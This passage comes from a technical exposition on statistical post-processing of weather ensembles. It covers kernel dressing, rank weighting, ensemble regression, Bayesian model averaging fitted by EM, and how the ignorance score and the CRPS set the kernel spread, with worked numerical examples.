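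The dressed ensemble also had better Brier scores than the raw one at all lead times, but the gain was significant only from day 4. Some of the gain came from having more members. When Wang scored a random 16 of the 512 dressed members, a smaller improvement remained. The verifications were again gridded data.

A multivariate kernel should also get the relations between sites right. Wang averaged the products of the forecast errors over all 91 pairs of the 14 sites and compared them with the covariances in the ensemble. The raw ensemble's covariances were too low from day 4 to day 10. The dressed ensemble's covariances matched the error products on every day except day 6, when they may have been too high, and Wang suspects that one summer of training data was too short.

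An ensemble can match the average covariance and still fail to separate cases with large covariance from cases with small covariance. In their earlier conference paper, Wang and Bishop sorted the pairs of sites into three equal groups by the covariance the ensemble predicted, then compared each group's predicted covariance with its errors. On day 9 the dressed ensemble came closest to the ideal line. On day 1 neither the raw nor the dressed ensemble had the right slope. Dressing adds the same matrix to every forecast of the season, so it can shift the line but cannot correct its slope.

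Correlated noise matters most when a user adds variables together. Energy companies and insurers use *cooling degree days*, which add up how far each day's mean temperature exceeds 65°F over a period. If the temperature error has a standard deviation of 2°F on each of three hot days, the error in the three-day total has a standard deviation of 3.5°F when the daily errors are independent and 6°F when they are fully correlated. Wang dressed three-day temperature forecasts for Boston with a kernel for all three days together and computed the degree days from each dressed member. The flatness test gave a probability of 0.74 for the new kernel, 0.02 for best-member dressing and 0.0001 for the raw ensemble. The last two were too narrow, and the new kernel had a significantly better ignorance score than either. The test covered a single site and a single summer, so the histograms had only four ranks.

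### Weighting and dressing by rank

For overdispersive ensembles, Wang suggested putting more of the noise draws around the central members than around the outer ones. Fortin and Favre turned this idea into a method for a single variable. They keep the best-member search but treat each rank separately:

1. Sort each past ensemble, find the member closest to the verification, and store its error in an archive for that member's rank.
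2. Sort the new ensemble and dress each member with errors from the archive for its own rank.
3. Give the member of rank $k$ the weight
$$w_k\propto\int_{(k-1)/K}^{k/K}u^{\alpha-1}(1-u)^{\alpha-1}\,du ,$$
and adjust $\alpha$ until the dressed forecasts have the same variance as the verifications.

With $\alpha=1$ all members have equal weight. A larger $\alpha$ moves weight towards the middle and narrows the forecast, and a smaller one moves it towards the extremes. For three members at −3, 0 and 3, equal weights give a variance of 6. With $\alpha=2$ the weights are 26%, 48% and 26% and the variance falls to 4.7. With $\alpha=0.5$ the variance rises to 7.1. Fortin and Favre expect the obvious choice, weighting each rank by the share of past cases in which it was the best, to miss the right variance.

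Fortin and Favre tested the method on artificial data. Each verification came from a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance drawn at random from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The ensemble's variance was that day's true variance times a random factor, which averaged 0.3 for narrow ensembles and 1.7 for wide ones. Ensembles had between 3 and 20 members. They used 15,000 cases to build the archive and another 15,000 for testing.

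Besides variance, they checked the *kurtosis*, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails. The verifications have a kurtosis of about 5 because they mix quiet and volatile days, and a forecast with a different kurtosis gets the chance of extremes wrong.

In the narrow case, both the rank method and Wang and Bishop's variance matching gave the right variance. Variance matching gave a kurtosis far above 5, so it overstated the chance of extremes. The rank method's kurtosis was slightly too low, but closer to 5 than the original best-member method's. In the wide case, variance matching was impossible, and the original method made the forecasts even wider. The rank method got the variance right, with a kurtosis still close to 5.

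The heavy tails come partly from how Fortin and Favre matched the variance. They multiplied archived best-member errors by a constant until the variance was right, and those errors include a few very large ones from days when the verification fell far outside the ensemble. A Gaussian kernel makes the tails too light instead. If the factor is fixed at 0.3, the ensemble contributes 0.9 of the average variance of 3, and the kernel contributes the other 2.1. The kurtosis of the dressed forecasts is then about 3.2, because most of their variance is the same every day.

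The rank method needs enough past cases for each rank. A summer of daily forecasts gives a 20-member ensemble fewer than five per rank on average, and if the ensemble is underdispersive, most of those cases fall in the two extreme ranks. Fortin and Favre call this need for data the method's major limitation. The method also requires ordering the members, and there is no obvious way to do that for several variables at once. Fortin and Favre propose ordering them by distance from the ensemble mean, but did not test this.

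### Ensemble regression

Variance matching corrects the ensemble mean only for bias. That is not enough for forecasts months ahead, whose mean often departs much further from normal than the evidence justifies. *Ensemble regression*, a method from the US Climate Prediction Center, pulls the forecasts towards climatology, then computes the kernel variance from correlations.

The variance split behind it appears in a presentation by Unger, van den Dool and colleagues (2005), *An evaluation of the probabilistic information in multi-model ensembles*. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the climatological variance of the verification, $R_m$ its correlation with the ensemble mean, and $R_i$ its correlation with individual members. A linear regression on the ensemble mean leaves a variance of $(1-R_m^2)\sigma_c^2$ unexplained. The method applies the regression to every member, and the scatter of the regressed members,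 $E^2$, covers part of that variance. The kernel covers the rest:

$$\sigma^2=(1-R_m^2)\,\sigma_c^2-E^2 .$$

This is the second target from above, with the variance of the dressed forecast equal to the mean squared error, applied after a regression.

In the version that Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2011) describe in *Post-processing through linear regression*, the scatter stays as the regression leaves it. The kernel variance is then

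$$\sigma^2=\Big(1-\frac{R_m^4}{R_i^2}\Big)\sigma_c^2 .$$

When the correlations are 0.94 for the mean and 0.90 for the members, the kernel spread is $0.19\,\sigma_c$. When they are 0.67 and 0.41, the kernel variance is negative, at $-0.20\,\sigma_c^2$, so the method fails again because the members scatter too widely for their skill.

Unger and colleagues avoid this problem in this example by rescaling the members' scatter before dressing. They set $E^2=(R_m^2-R_i^2)\sigma_c^2$, the extra variance that the ensemble mean explains compared with a single member. The kernel variance becomes $(1-2R_m^2+R_i^2)\sigma_c^2$, and the kernel spread for the second pair of correlations is $0.52\,\sigma_c$. This rule tends to assign more of the variance to the kernel. For a very large, perfect ensemble, where $R_i=R_m^2$, the unscaled formula correctly gives no kernel at all, while the rescaled one shrinks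 a scatter that was already right and replaces the lost variance with fixed noise.

How much separate kernels improve on a single Gaussian around the regressed mean depends on the forecast. Unger and colleagues found that the two had very similar CRPS, with the kernels slightly better. In *Ensemble Processing*, Unger compares them on forecasts of sea surface temperature in the Niño 3.4 region of the tropical Pacific, six months ahead, scored by improvement in CRPS over climatology, where 1 is perfect. For the US Climate Forecast System alone, the kernels scored 0.29 and the single Gaussian 0.13. For a combination of several forecast systems, the kernels scored 0.32 and the single Gaussian 0.35.

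Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem are more critical. They tested the method on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simplified convecting fluid, with 500-member ensembles from a model that had one slightly wrong parameter. At intermediate lead times, the added noise gave the corrected forecasts a larger squared error than the uncorrected ones. This is a weak objection to a probability forecast, because random noise raises the squared error of any single value. The dressed ensemble's variance equalled the squared error of its mean, as intended. Their stronger objection is that the noise smoothed the distributions of forecast errors, which had several peaks, into something close to a Gaussian.

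The method improved real seasonal forecasts from single models more than it improved forecasts that combined them. Collins (2016), in *Assessment of Ensemble Regression to Combine and Weight Seasonal Forecasts*, applied it to winter temperature forecasts that North American climate models started on 1 November. The test covered 29 winters and left out each in turn. For almost every model, the regressed forecasts had better Brier scores and more reliable probabilities than forecasts made by counting members. When Collins combined all the models, the advantage over counting was slight, and the combined forecast was somewhat underconfident.

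The method's derivation assumes that every member is equally likely to be the best forecast, which is reasonable for exchangeable members but not for a mixture of good and poor models. *Skill-based consolidation of multi-model ensembles using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Collins, Unger and O'Lenic, 2008) therefore proposes keeping the regression kernels and using Bayesian model averaging to estimate how likely each model is to supply the best forecast. The paper applies this to Canadian and US ensemble forecasts for the second week ahead.

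## How does Bayesian model averaging estimate the weights and the kernel spread?

Raftery and colleagues write down the predictive distribution with unknown weights and an unknown kernel spread, then choose the values that make the past verifications most probable, without having to decide which member was best on a given day. Variance matching and ensemble regression instead calculate the kernel spread from long-run averages and usually treat all members alike.

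### The model

Each member $x_k$ first gets its own linear correction,

$$m_k=a_k+b_kx_k ,$$

with coefficients from an ordinary regression of past verifications on that member's past forecasts. The predictive density is

$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac1\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-m_k}{\sigma}\right),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1 .$$

Each member has its own weight, but all members share one $\sigma$. With equal weights, this is the dressing formula applied to corrected members.

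The slope $b_k$ is usually below 1, so it pulls the forecast towards the average of the training data. It also pulls the members closer together, which plain dressing cannot do. In *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, Jewson criticised a 2003 draft of the method that lacked this regression. Jewson objected that a single $\sigma$ had to set the average width of the forecast, the size of its daily changes in width and the smoothness of its shape, and that no value of $\sigma$ could correct an ensemble that was too wide. The slope in the published version meets part of this objection, but $\sigma$ still sets both the width and the smoothness.

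The training data are $N$ cases, each a forecast and a verification for one station on one day of the training window. Write $g_{kn}$ for the density that member $k$'s kernel gave to the verification $y_n$ in case $n$. The *likelihood* is the density that the model gives to all the verifications together, and its logarithm is

$$\ell(w,\sigma)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,g_{kn}.$$

Maximising $\ell$ is the same as minimising the average ignorance score over the training cases.

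Adding up the logarithms treats the errors at different stations and on different days as independent. They are not, because a front that arrives late causes errors at many stations at once. Raftery and colleagues expect this to matter little, because they need the distribution at only one station at a time.

### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

The log-likelihood has no closed-form maximum because the sum over members is inside the logarithm. The *expectation-maximisation algorithm*, or EM, therefore treats the identity of the "best" member in each case as missing data. The best member is the one whose kernel the verification was drawn from. If the best members were known, each member's weight would be the share of cases in which it was best, and $\sigma^2$ would be the average squared error of the best members.

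The forecaster doesn't know, but can calculate probabilities. Given current values of the weights and $\sigma$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that member $k$ was the best in case $n$:

$$z_{kn}=\frac{w_k\,g_{kn}}{\sum_j w_j\,g_{jn}} .$$

This is the expectation step. The maximisation step then treats these probabilities as fractional memberships and maximises

$$Q=\sum_n\sum_k z_{kn}\left[\ln w_k-\ln\sigma-\frac{(y_n-m_{kn})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

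The weights appear only in the term $\sum_k N_k\ln w_k$, where $N_k=\sum_n z_{kn}$ is the number of cases credited to member $k$. Because the weights must add up to 1, the maximum requires $N_k/w_k$ to be the same for every member, which gives

$$w_k=\frac{N_k}{N}.$$

For the kernel spread, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $N/\sigma=\sum_n\sum_k z_{kn}(y_n-m_{kn})^2/\sigma^3$, and so

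$$\sigma^2=\frac1N\sum_n\sum_k z_{kn}\,(y_n-m_{kn})^2 .$$

(Raftery and colleagues print this last formula with the uncorrected forecasts. Their kernels are centred on the corrected ones, so the corrected ones belong here too.)

The new values go back into the expectation step, and the two steps alternate until the values barely change. No iteration lowers the likelihood. Raftery and colleagues then adjust $\sigma$ once more to give the best CRPS on the training data.

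Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting, in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, adapt the steps to ensembles with exchangeable members. They fit one regression to the whole group and average the credit $z_{kn}$ within it, so its members get equal weights. If the entire ensemble is exchangeable, the weights are $1/K$ and the algorithm estimates only $\sigma$.

### One round by hand

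Take two members, three past cases and starting values of $\sigma^2=4$ and equal weights. The forecasts in the table already include the regression correction.

| Case | Corrected forecasts | Verification | Squared errors | Credit $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 14 | 11 | 1, 9 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 2 | 12, 13 | 15 | 9, 4 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| 3 | 8, 11 | 8 | 0, 9 | 0.75, 0.25 |

In case 1, the densities of the two kernels at the verification are proportional to $e^{-1/8}=0.88$ and $e^{-9/8}=0.32$. The first member's credit is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.32), or 0.73. Averaging each member's credit over the three cases gives weights of 0.61 and 0.39.

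To estimate the kernel variance, we multiply each squared error by its credit, add the products within each case, and average over the three cases. The cases contribute 3.15, 5.74 and 2.21, so $\sigma^2=3.70$.

Picking the closest member each time would give squared errors of 1, 4 and 0, which average only 1.67. Best-member dressing on a single variable would use that smaller value. But with a kernel spread of 2 and members only one to four units apart, we cannot tell which kernel a single verification came from. EM therefore also counts the larger errors, weighting each by the probability that it belongs to the right member. Roulston and Smith reduced this uncertainty by using many variables to find the best member, but as Raftery and colleagues point out, their method required one member to be the best on all of them. BMA lets the best member differ between stations and days.

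A second round gives weights of 0.70 and 0.30 and a kernel variance of 3.36. With further rounds, the first member ends up with all the weight and $\sigma^2$ settles at 3.33, that member's mean squared error. Three cases are too few to justify giving the second member any weight.

### Local maxima and infinite likelihoods

EM can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood that is lower than the global maximum. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* that this is a serious risk for Gaussian mixtures in general. Even with well-separated, equally weighted components and unlimited data, a local maximum can be arbitrarily worse than the global one, and EM from a random start is very likely to reach a bad solution when there are many components.

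BMA is easier than that problem because the regression has already fixed the centres of the components. For any given $\sigma$, the log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the weights, so it is concave in the weights and has no false peaks. Any false peaks must come from $\sigma$, and a forecaster can check for them by starting from several values of $\sigma$. A weight that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, because the expectation step multiplies by the old weight. Fraley, Raftery and colleagues start from equal weights and standard deviations of 1 in *Probabilistic Forecasting using Ensembles and Bayesian Model Averaging*, the manual for their software.

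Giving each member its own spread can make maximum likelihood estimation fail, although it seems less crude than a shared $\sigma$, since a poor member should presumably have a wider kernel than a good one. *Uncertainty Quantification of Mass Models using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (2023), which applies the method to models of atomic nuclei, uses separate spreads and calls this more natural.

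In case 3 of the worked example, the first member forecast exactly 8, and the verification was 8. Suppose the second member keeps a spread of 2, so that it can account for cases 1 and 2, while the first member's spread shrinks towards zero. The density at the verification in case 3 then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. With equal weights, the log-likelihood is −3.2 when the first spread is 0.01 and 1.4 when it is 0.0001, compared with −6.1 for the best fit with a shared spread. The fit with the highest likelihood would therefore treat the first member as certain to be exactly right, which is useless as a forecast.

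A shared spread prevents this. As $\sigma$ shrinks for all members, the densities in cases 1 and 2 fall much faster than the density in case 3 rises. The likelihood could grow without bound only if some member matched the verification exactly in every case.

Exact matches are rare in real data, but near matches cause similar problems. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) describes the resulting spurious maxima, which have a high likelihood and a component with very small variance and weight. Once EM comes near a point where the likelihood is infinite, it moves towards that point extremely fast. Chen (2016), in *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*, recommends adding a penalty to the likelihood of normal mixtures, and warns that many users wrongly assume that maximum likelihood without a penalty converges on the truth as data accumulate.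 The software of Fraley and colleagues uses a shared spread by default and offers separate spreads as an option.

### Two clusters at Packwood

Raftery and colleagues illustrate the method with a 48-hour temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, for 14 June 2000. The five members disagreed sharply. Each member in the table is named after the analysis it started from.

| | AVN | ETA | NGM | GEM | NOGAPS |
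|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (K) | 284.5 | 290.6 | 291.7 | 290.0 | 283.9 |
| Corrected forecast (K) | 285.2 | 291.2 | 292.4 | 290.8 | 285.5 |
| Weight | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Two members lay near 285 kelvins (12°C) and three near 291 (18°C). The two cooler members had a total weight of 0.46 and the three warmer ones 0.54, so the predictive density had two peaks of similar size. The verifying temperature, 292.6 kelvins, was above all five members but inside the 90% interval of the BMA forecast.

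The variance of a BMA forecast splits in the same way as that of a plain dressed ensemble, with weights in the averages:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(m_k-\bar m)^2}_{\text{between members}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{within members}},\qquad \bar m=\sum_k w_k m_k .$$

For Packwood the weighted mean $\bar m$ is 288.4 kelvins, a temperature that no member forecast. The members' squared distances from it, multiplied by their weights, add up to

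$$3.90+2.11+0.48+1.38+0.68\approx 8.5 ,$$

in the order of the table. That is the between-member variance, in squared kelvins. The within-member variance must have been smaller still, because the forecast had two peaks. Two tight groups 5.8 kelvins apart merge into one peak unless $\sigma$ is below about 2.9, which puts $\sigma^2$ below 8.5. On this day the disagreement between members supplied at least half of the forecast's variance.

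Raftery and colleagues use the split to explain why the Washington ensemble's spread was informative but too small. The raw ensemble contains only the between-member part. When all five members agree, the BMA forecast still has a standard deviation of $\sigma$.

### Why the third-best member got almost no weight

The NGM member had the lowest weight, 0.03, although its root-mean-square error over the training period was the third lowest of the five. After correction, the errors were 3.11 for AVN, 3.17 for ETA, 3.22 for NGM, 3.36 for GEM and 3.49 for NOGAPS.

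Putting the expectation step into the weight update shows what happened. The new weight is

$$w_k^{\text{new}}=w_k\cdot\frac1N\sum_n\frac{g_{kn}}{p_n},$$

where $p_n$ is the density that the whole mixture gave to the verification. A member gains weight if, on average, it gives the verification more density than the mixture does. Being close to the verification on a day when the other members are close as well adds little, because $p_n$ is then already high. The large ratios come from days when the rest of the ensemble missed.

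The analyses for the NGM, ETA and AVN members came from the same US organisation, and the NGM forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the ETA forecasts and 0.95 with the AVN forecasts. NGM was therefore seldom right when ETA was wrong, and it was slightly worse overall. GEM, the Canadian member, had correlations of only about 0.9 with the others, so it was more often right when they were wrong, and it received a weight of 0.24 despite its larger error.

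In the extreme case of two identical members, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, so any split between them fits equally well. A low weight can mean that a member is redundant rather than poor. If the ensemble had not included ETA, NGM would probably have received much of ETA's weight.

Raftery and colleagues found that NGM's weight stayed low throughout the test period, averaging under 0.04. When they dropped the member, the coverage and width of the 90% intervals, the ignorance score and the CRPS were unchanged to the reported precision. The university removed it from the ensemble in August 2000. Raftery and colleagues advise checking other variables and lead times before removing a member, since one that adds nothing to temperature forecasts may be useful for something else.

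### Results on real forecasts

For the Washington ensemble's temperature forecasts from January to June 2000, BMA's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the observations and averaged 9.6 kelvins wide, 66% narrower than climatology's 28.3 kelvins. The PIT histogram was close to flat.

The exact 90.0% coverage is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because Raftery and colleagues chose the length of the training window on the same data, partly to reach that figure. Climatology is also an easy baseline to beat here, since it was a single distribution for all stations and the whole period, mixing winter with early summer and mountains with coast. Sea level pressure depends much less on terrain and season, so its results are stronger evidence of sharpness. For pressure, the 90% intervals covered 90.4% of observations and had an average width of 8.3 millibars, against 21.8 for climatology.

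The weighted mean $\bar m$ also serves as a single-valued forecast. For temperature, its root-mean-square error was 2.94 kelvins, 8% below the ensemble mean's 3.18 and 7% below the best raw member's 3.15. Most of that gain came from the regression, since the best corrected member had an error of 3.01. For pressure, the errors were 2.59 millibars for the weighted mean, 2.66 for the best corrected member and 2.73 for the ensemble mean.

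The study compared BMA with climatology and the uncorrected ensemble, but not with another correction method. The results therefore show that BMA calibrates this ensemble, but not that it needs separate kernels or unequal weights to do so.

### Six simulated ensembles

Raftery and colleagues also tested BMA on artificial ensembles, which they built by replacing the temperatures in the same data set with random numbers, because they worried that a method made for underdispersive ensembles would make better ensembles worse.

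In experiments 1, 5 and 6 the ensemble was informative. Each station and day had its own true mean, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 286 and variance 66.8, and its own true variance, which averaged 6. The verification and the five members were scattered around the same true mean. In experiments 2, 3 and 4 the members were independent of the verification, which was always drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the percentage of verifications inside each interval.

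| Experiment | Ensemble | Raw range (ideal 66.7) | BMA 66.7% interval | BMA 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | informative, right spread | 66.7 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| 2 | uninformative, right spread | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.1 |
| 3 | uninformative, too narrow | 41.5 | 66.4 | 90.0 |
| 4 | uninformative, too wide | 84.6 | 66.5 | 90.1 |
| 5 | informative, too narrow | 22.8 | 68.4 | 90.4 |
| 6 | informative, too wide | 91.3 | 72.0 | 91.9 |

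The raw figures for experiments 5 and 6 don't match the described set-up. In that description, the members have a quarter and four times the true variance, as in experiments 3 and 4, so the raw coverage should be the same as in those experiments. The reported figures would fit if the standard deviation, rather than the variance, had been changed by those factors, so the raw ensembles may look worse than they should.

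BMA worked well on the uninformative ensembles because of the regression. When the forecasts are unrelated to the outcome, the slopes are close to zero, so all members move to the long-run average and the forecast's width comes entirely from $\sigma$. The result is climatology, the best forecast possible from a useless ensemble. The regression is also why BMA worked on the overdispersive ensemble in experiment 4.

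For an informative ensemble the slope cannot go so far. A member equals the true mean plus its own scatter, so its regression slope is

$$b=\frac{66.8}{66.8+S^2},$$

where $S^2$ is the members' variance. In experiment 1, $S^2$ averages 6 and the slope is 0.92; Raftery and colleagues report about 0.90. In experiment 6, with $S^2=24$, it is 0.74. The correction then reduces the members' variance from 24 to 13, still more than twice the 6 of the verification. Adding kernels to this makes the forecast too wide, and the 66.7% interval covers 72.0%.

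The slope also damps the forecast too much. The mean of five members is less noisy than any one of them, so in experiment 6 its slope should be 0.93 instead of 0.74. With that slope, the ensemble mean would have an error of about 3.2, compared with 3.7 for BMA.

Raftery and colleagues say such overdispersion is rare in practice, but it is less rare in current ensembles. Experiment 1 may matter more in the long run, because there BMA took an ensemble that needed no correction and made it slightly too wide.

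### What is Bayesian about it?

In statistics, *Bayesian model averaging* is an older method with a different way of setting weights. It starts from several statistical models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities with the data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write the result as

$$\Pr(M_k\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,\Pr(M_k)}{\sum_j p(y\mid M_j)\,\Pr(M_j)} .$$

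Here $p(y\mid M_k)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to all the data at once, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters.

Raftery and colleagues introduce their method as an extension of classical Bayesian model averaging, and describe $w_k$ as the posterior probability that forecast $k$ is the best. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) still calls the weights posterior probabilities. But the two methods add and multiply in a different order. With equal priors and kernels that have no free parameters, the classical weight is proportional to $\prod_n g_{kn}$, so each model has to fit every case by itself. The forecasting version maximises $\prod_n\sum_k w_kg_{kn}$, so different members can fit different cases.

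Suppose that two members compete over 100 days, and that on each day the better one gives the verification twice the density that the other does. Member A is better on 55 days and member B on 45. The classical odds are $2^{55}$ to $2^{45}$, or 1,024 to 1 for A. The mixture likelihood is

$$55\ln(1+w)+45\ln(2-w)$$

up to a constant, where $w$ is A's weight, and its maximum is at $w=0.65$. After 200 days with the same proportions, the classical odds exceed a million to one, while the mixture weight is still 0.65.

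A member's weight is also different from the share of days on which it was closest, which is 55% in this example. Kernel noise sometimes puts the verification nearer to B even when it came from A's kernel. Fraley and colleagues call it a heuristic interpretation to read a component as "the distribution if this member is the most skilful".

Only the expectation step is Bayesian in the strict sense. It treats the weights as prior probabilities that each member is the best in a given case, and uses Bayes' rule to turn them into the posterior probabilities $z_{kn}$. The weights themselves are maximum-likelihood estimates, with no prior or posterior. Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes* because the prior is estimated from the data. Fraley and colleagues report that a fully Bayesian fit gives similar predictions and also estimates the uncertainty of the weights, but requires much more computation.

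The closer relative is *stacking*, which chooses weights directly for the quality of the combined forecast. Yao and colleagues choose them to maximise

$$\frac1N\sum_n\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_n\mid y_{-n},M_k),$$

where $y_{-n}$ is all the data except case $n$. Apart from the leave-one-out step, this is the BMA likelihood with the component densities held fixed. In BMA the regression and $\sigma$ have already seen the verifications on which the fit judges them, so the training score is somewhat too good.

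Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, generated data from a linear model with 15 variables and combined 15 models that used one variable each, so none was the true model. Over 5,000 new data points, classical averaging put all its weight on one model, and stacking predicted far better. When they included the true model, stacking did nearly as well as classical averaging, which is optimal in that case.

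One objection to using BMA in forecasting is that no member of a weather ensemble is true. Classical averaging is meant for cases where one of the candidates generated the data, which statisticians call the $\mathcal M$-closed setting. If none did, it ends up choosing the single candidate closest to the truth, as Yao and colleagues explain. For an ensemble, that would mean discarding all members but one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, adds that the classical weights ignore correlations among the forecasts.

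Neither criticism applies to the mixture weights. They converge on a single member only if the best mixture has only one, and the NGM result shows that they do respond to correlation. They also make sense without a true member, because they are the weights that give the mixture the best ignorance score on past data. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) also supports such weights on Bayesian grounds, for problems where a true model exists but nobody can use it directly. The objection is therefore much more a problem for the name "posterior model probability" than for the forecasts.

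The best mixture of kernels can still be a poor forecast if the verification tends to fall between the members. Suppose that two members always miss by about 2°C in opposite directions, and that which one is too warm changes at random from day to day. Their average is then almost exactly right, but the verification is always about 2°C from the centre of each kernel, so the fitted $\sigma^2$ is about 4 and the forecast variance about 8. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because the model assumes that one member at a time is right.

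## Which score should set the kernel spread, and should it change from day to day?

A forecaster who maximises the likelihood is choosing the kernel spread that minimises the ignorance score, but could minimise another score instead, such as the CRPS. If the model has the right form, the choice of score hardly matters, because with enough data any strictly proper score leads to the true parameters. Dressed forecasts never have exactly the right form, so the ignorance score and the CRPS usually give different kernel spreads.

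### One bad miss in ten

Suppose that a single Gaussian kernel sits on a single forecast, and that the last ten forecast errors were nine of 1°C and one of 6°C. The average ignorance is

$$\ln\sigma+\tfrac12\ln 2\pi+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac1N\sum_n e_n^2 ,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error. That is (9 + 36)/10 = 4.5, so σ is 2.12°C. The one bad miss supplies 36 of the 45 squared degrees.

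For the CRPS of a Gaussian forecast with error $e$, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],\qquad z=\frac e\sigma .$$

Its derivative with respect to σ is $2\varphi(z)-1/\sqrt\pi$, so the best σ satisfies

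$$\frac1N\sum_n\varphi\!\left(\frac{e_n}{\sigma}\right)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi}\approx 0.282 .$$

At σ = 1.44°C, each of the nine small errors contributes 0.313 and the large one practically nothing, which makes the average 0.282.

This condition explains why the CRPS resists outliers. For a miss of 6°C, $\varphi$ is already almost zero and cannot fall below it, so a miss of 12°C has nearly the same effect on σ. The σ chosen by the CRPS would stay at 1.44°C, while the σ chosen by the likelihood would rise to 3.9°C. The CRPS does not always give the narrower kernel, however. If all ten errors were 1°C, the likelihood would give a σ of 1.00°C and the CRPS 1.20°C.

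| | Likelihood fit | CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel spread σ | 2.12°C | 1.44°C |
| Average ignorance | 2.17 | 2.37 |
| Average CRPS | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Width of 90% interval | 7.0°C | 4.7°C |
| Chance given to a miss of 6°C or more | 1 in 210 | 1 in 32,000 |

Neither kernel describes errors like these. The likelihood kernel is much too wide for nine days out of ten, and it still gives the bad miss far too little probability. The CRPS kernel suits the ordinary days better but gives the bad miss almost no probability. Using the CRPS kernel may be acceptable to someone who wants a sensible range for tomorrow's temperature, but it is dangerous for someone who must insure against rare large errors.

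### Likelihood first, CRPS second

Raftery and colleagues used both scores, in that order. The EM algorithm has simple explicit steps for maximising the likelihood. The CRPS has no such steps, because it depends on the whole predictive distribution and not only on its density at the verification. For a dressed forecast it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sum_k w_k\,A(y-m_k,\sigma)-\frac12\sum_k\sum_l w_kw_l\,A(m_k-m_l,\sqrt2\,\sigma),$$

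where $A(u,\tau)$ is the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean $u$ and standard deviation $\tau$. With 50 members, the second sum runs over 1,225 different pairs for every training case, and the computer has to repeat it for each trial value of the parameters. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015), which combines two distributions in one forecast, also turned to maximum likelihood because minimum-CRPS fitting took so much computing.

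Searching over σ alone takes much less computation. Raftery and colleagues tried a range of values around the likelihood estimate, kept the other parameters fixed, and took the σ with the lowest CRPS on the training data. They chose the CRPS because it adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds, which makes it appropriate when the forecaster mainly wants good prediction intervals. The weights are not refitted to the new σ, so the result is not the fit with the lowest possible CRPS.

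### Too wide or too narrow

The two scores also differ in how they penalise a wrong spread. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared forecasts that have the right shape and mean but are too wide or too narrow by the same factor. If the truth is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a forecast with standard deviation 2 has an average ignorance 0.32 above the perfect forecast's, and one with standard deviation 0.5 has an excess of 0.81. The CRPS penalises the wide forecast more, with an excess of 0.092 compared with 0.046 for the narrow one.

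That ratio of two follows from a result by Buchweitz and colleagues, who proved that, under the CRPS, a forecast too wide by a factor $c$ has an excess exactly $c$ times that of a forecast too narrow by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution. The ignorance score penalizes the wide forecast less than the narrow one for the Gaussian and for most of the other scale families they examined, but not for all of them. A forecaster unsure of the right spread should therefore err on the wide side under the ignorance score and on the narrow side under the CRPS.

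The same pattern appeared in two real collections of forecasts, one of Covid-19 deaths and one from a retail sales competition. Forecasters who issued relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high by ignorance as by CRPS. The theorem applies when the whole width of the forecast scales by one factor, as with a single kernel. In a dressed ensemble, changing σ does not change the scatter of the members, so it has less effect on the total width.

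### What happened on real forecasts

Gneiting and colleagues compared the two criteria on the Washington ensemble. Their forecast was a single Gaussian whose mean was a weighted sum of the members and whose variance was a linear function of the ensemble variance. They trained it on a sliding window of 40 days and tested it on 39 days in spring 2000.

| | Coverage of 66.7% interval | Average width | Ignorance | CRPS |
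|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, likelihood fit | 68.1% | 4.92 mb | 2.327 | 1.394 |
| Pressure, CRPS fit | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 2.326 | 1.393 |
| Temperature, likelihood fit | 72.7% | 5.92 K | 2.490 | 1.615 |
| Temperature, CRPS fit | 68.6% | 5.43 K | 2.487 | 1.606 |

The likelihood fit gave forecasts that were too wide, especially for temperature. Its ignorance score on the test data was even slightly worse than that of the CRPS fit, although it was fitted by minimising ignorance. A plausible reason is that a few large forecast errors in the training window widened the forecasts for days without such errors. The differences in score are tiny, so the case for the CRPS here rests mostly on its narrower intervals.

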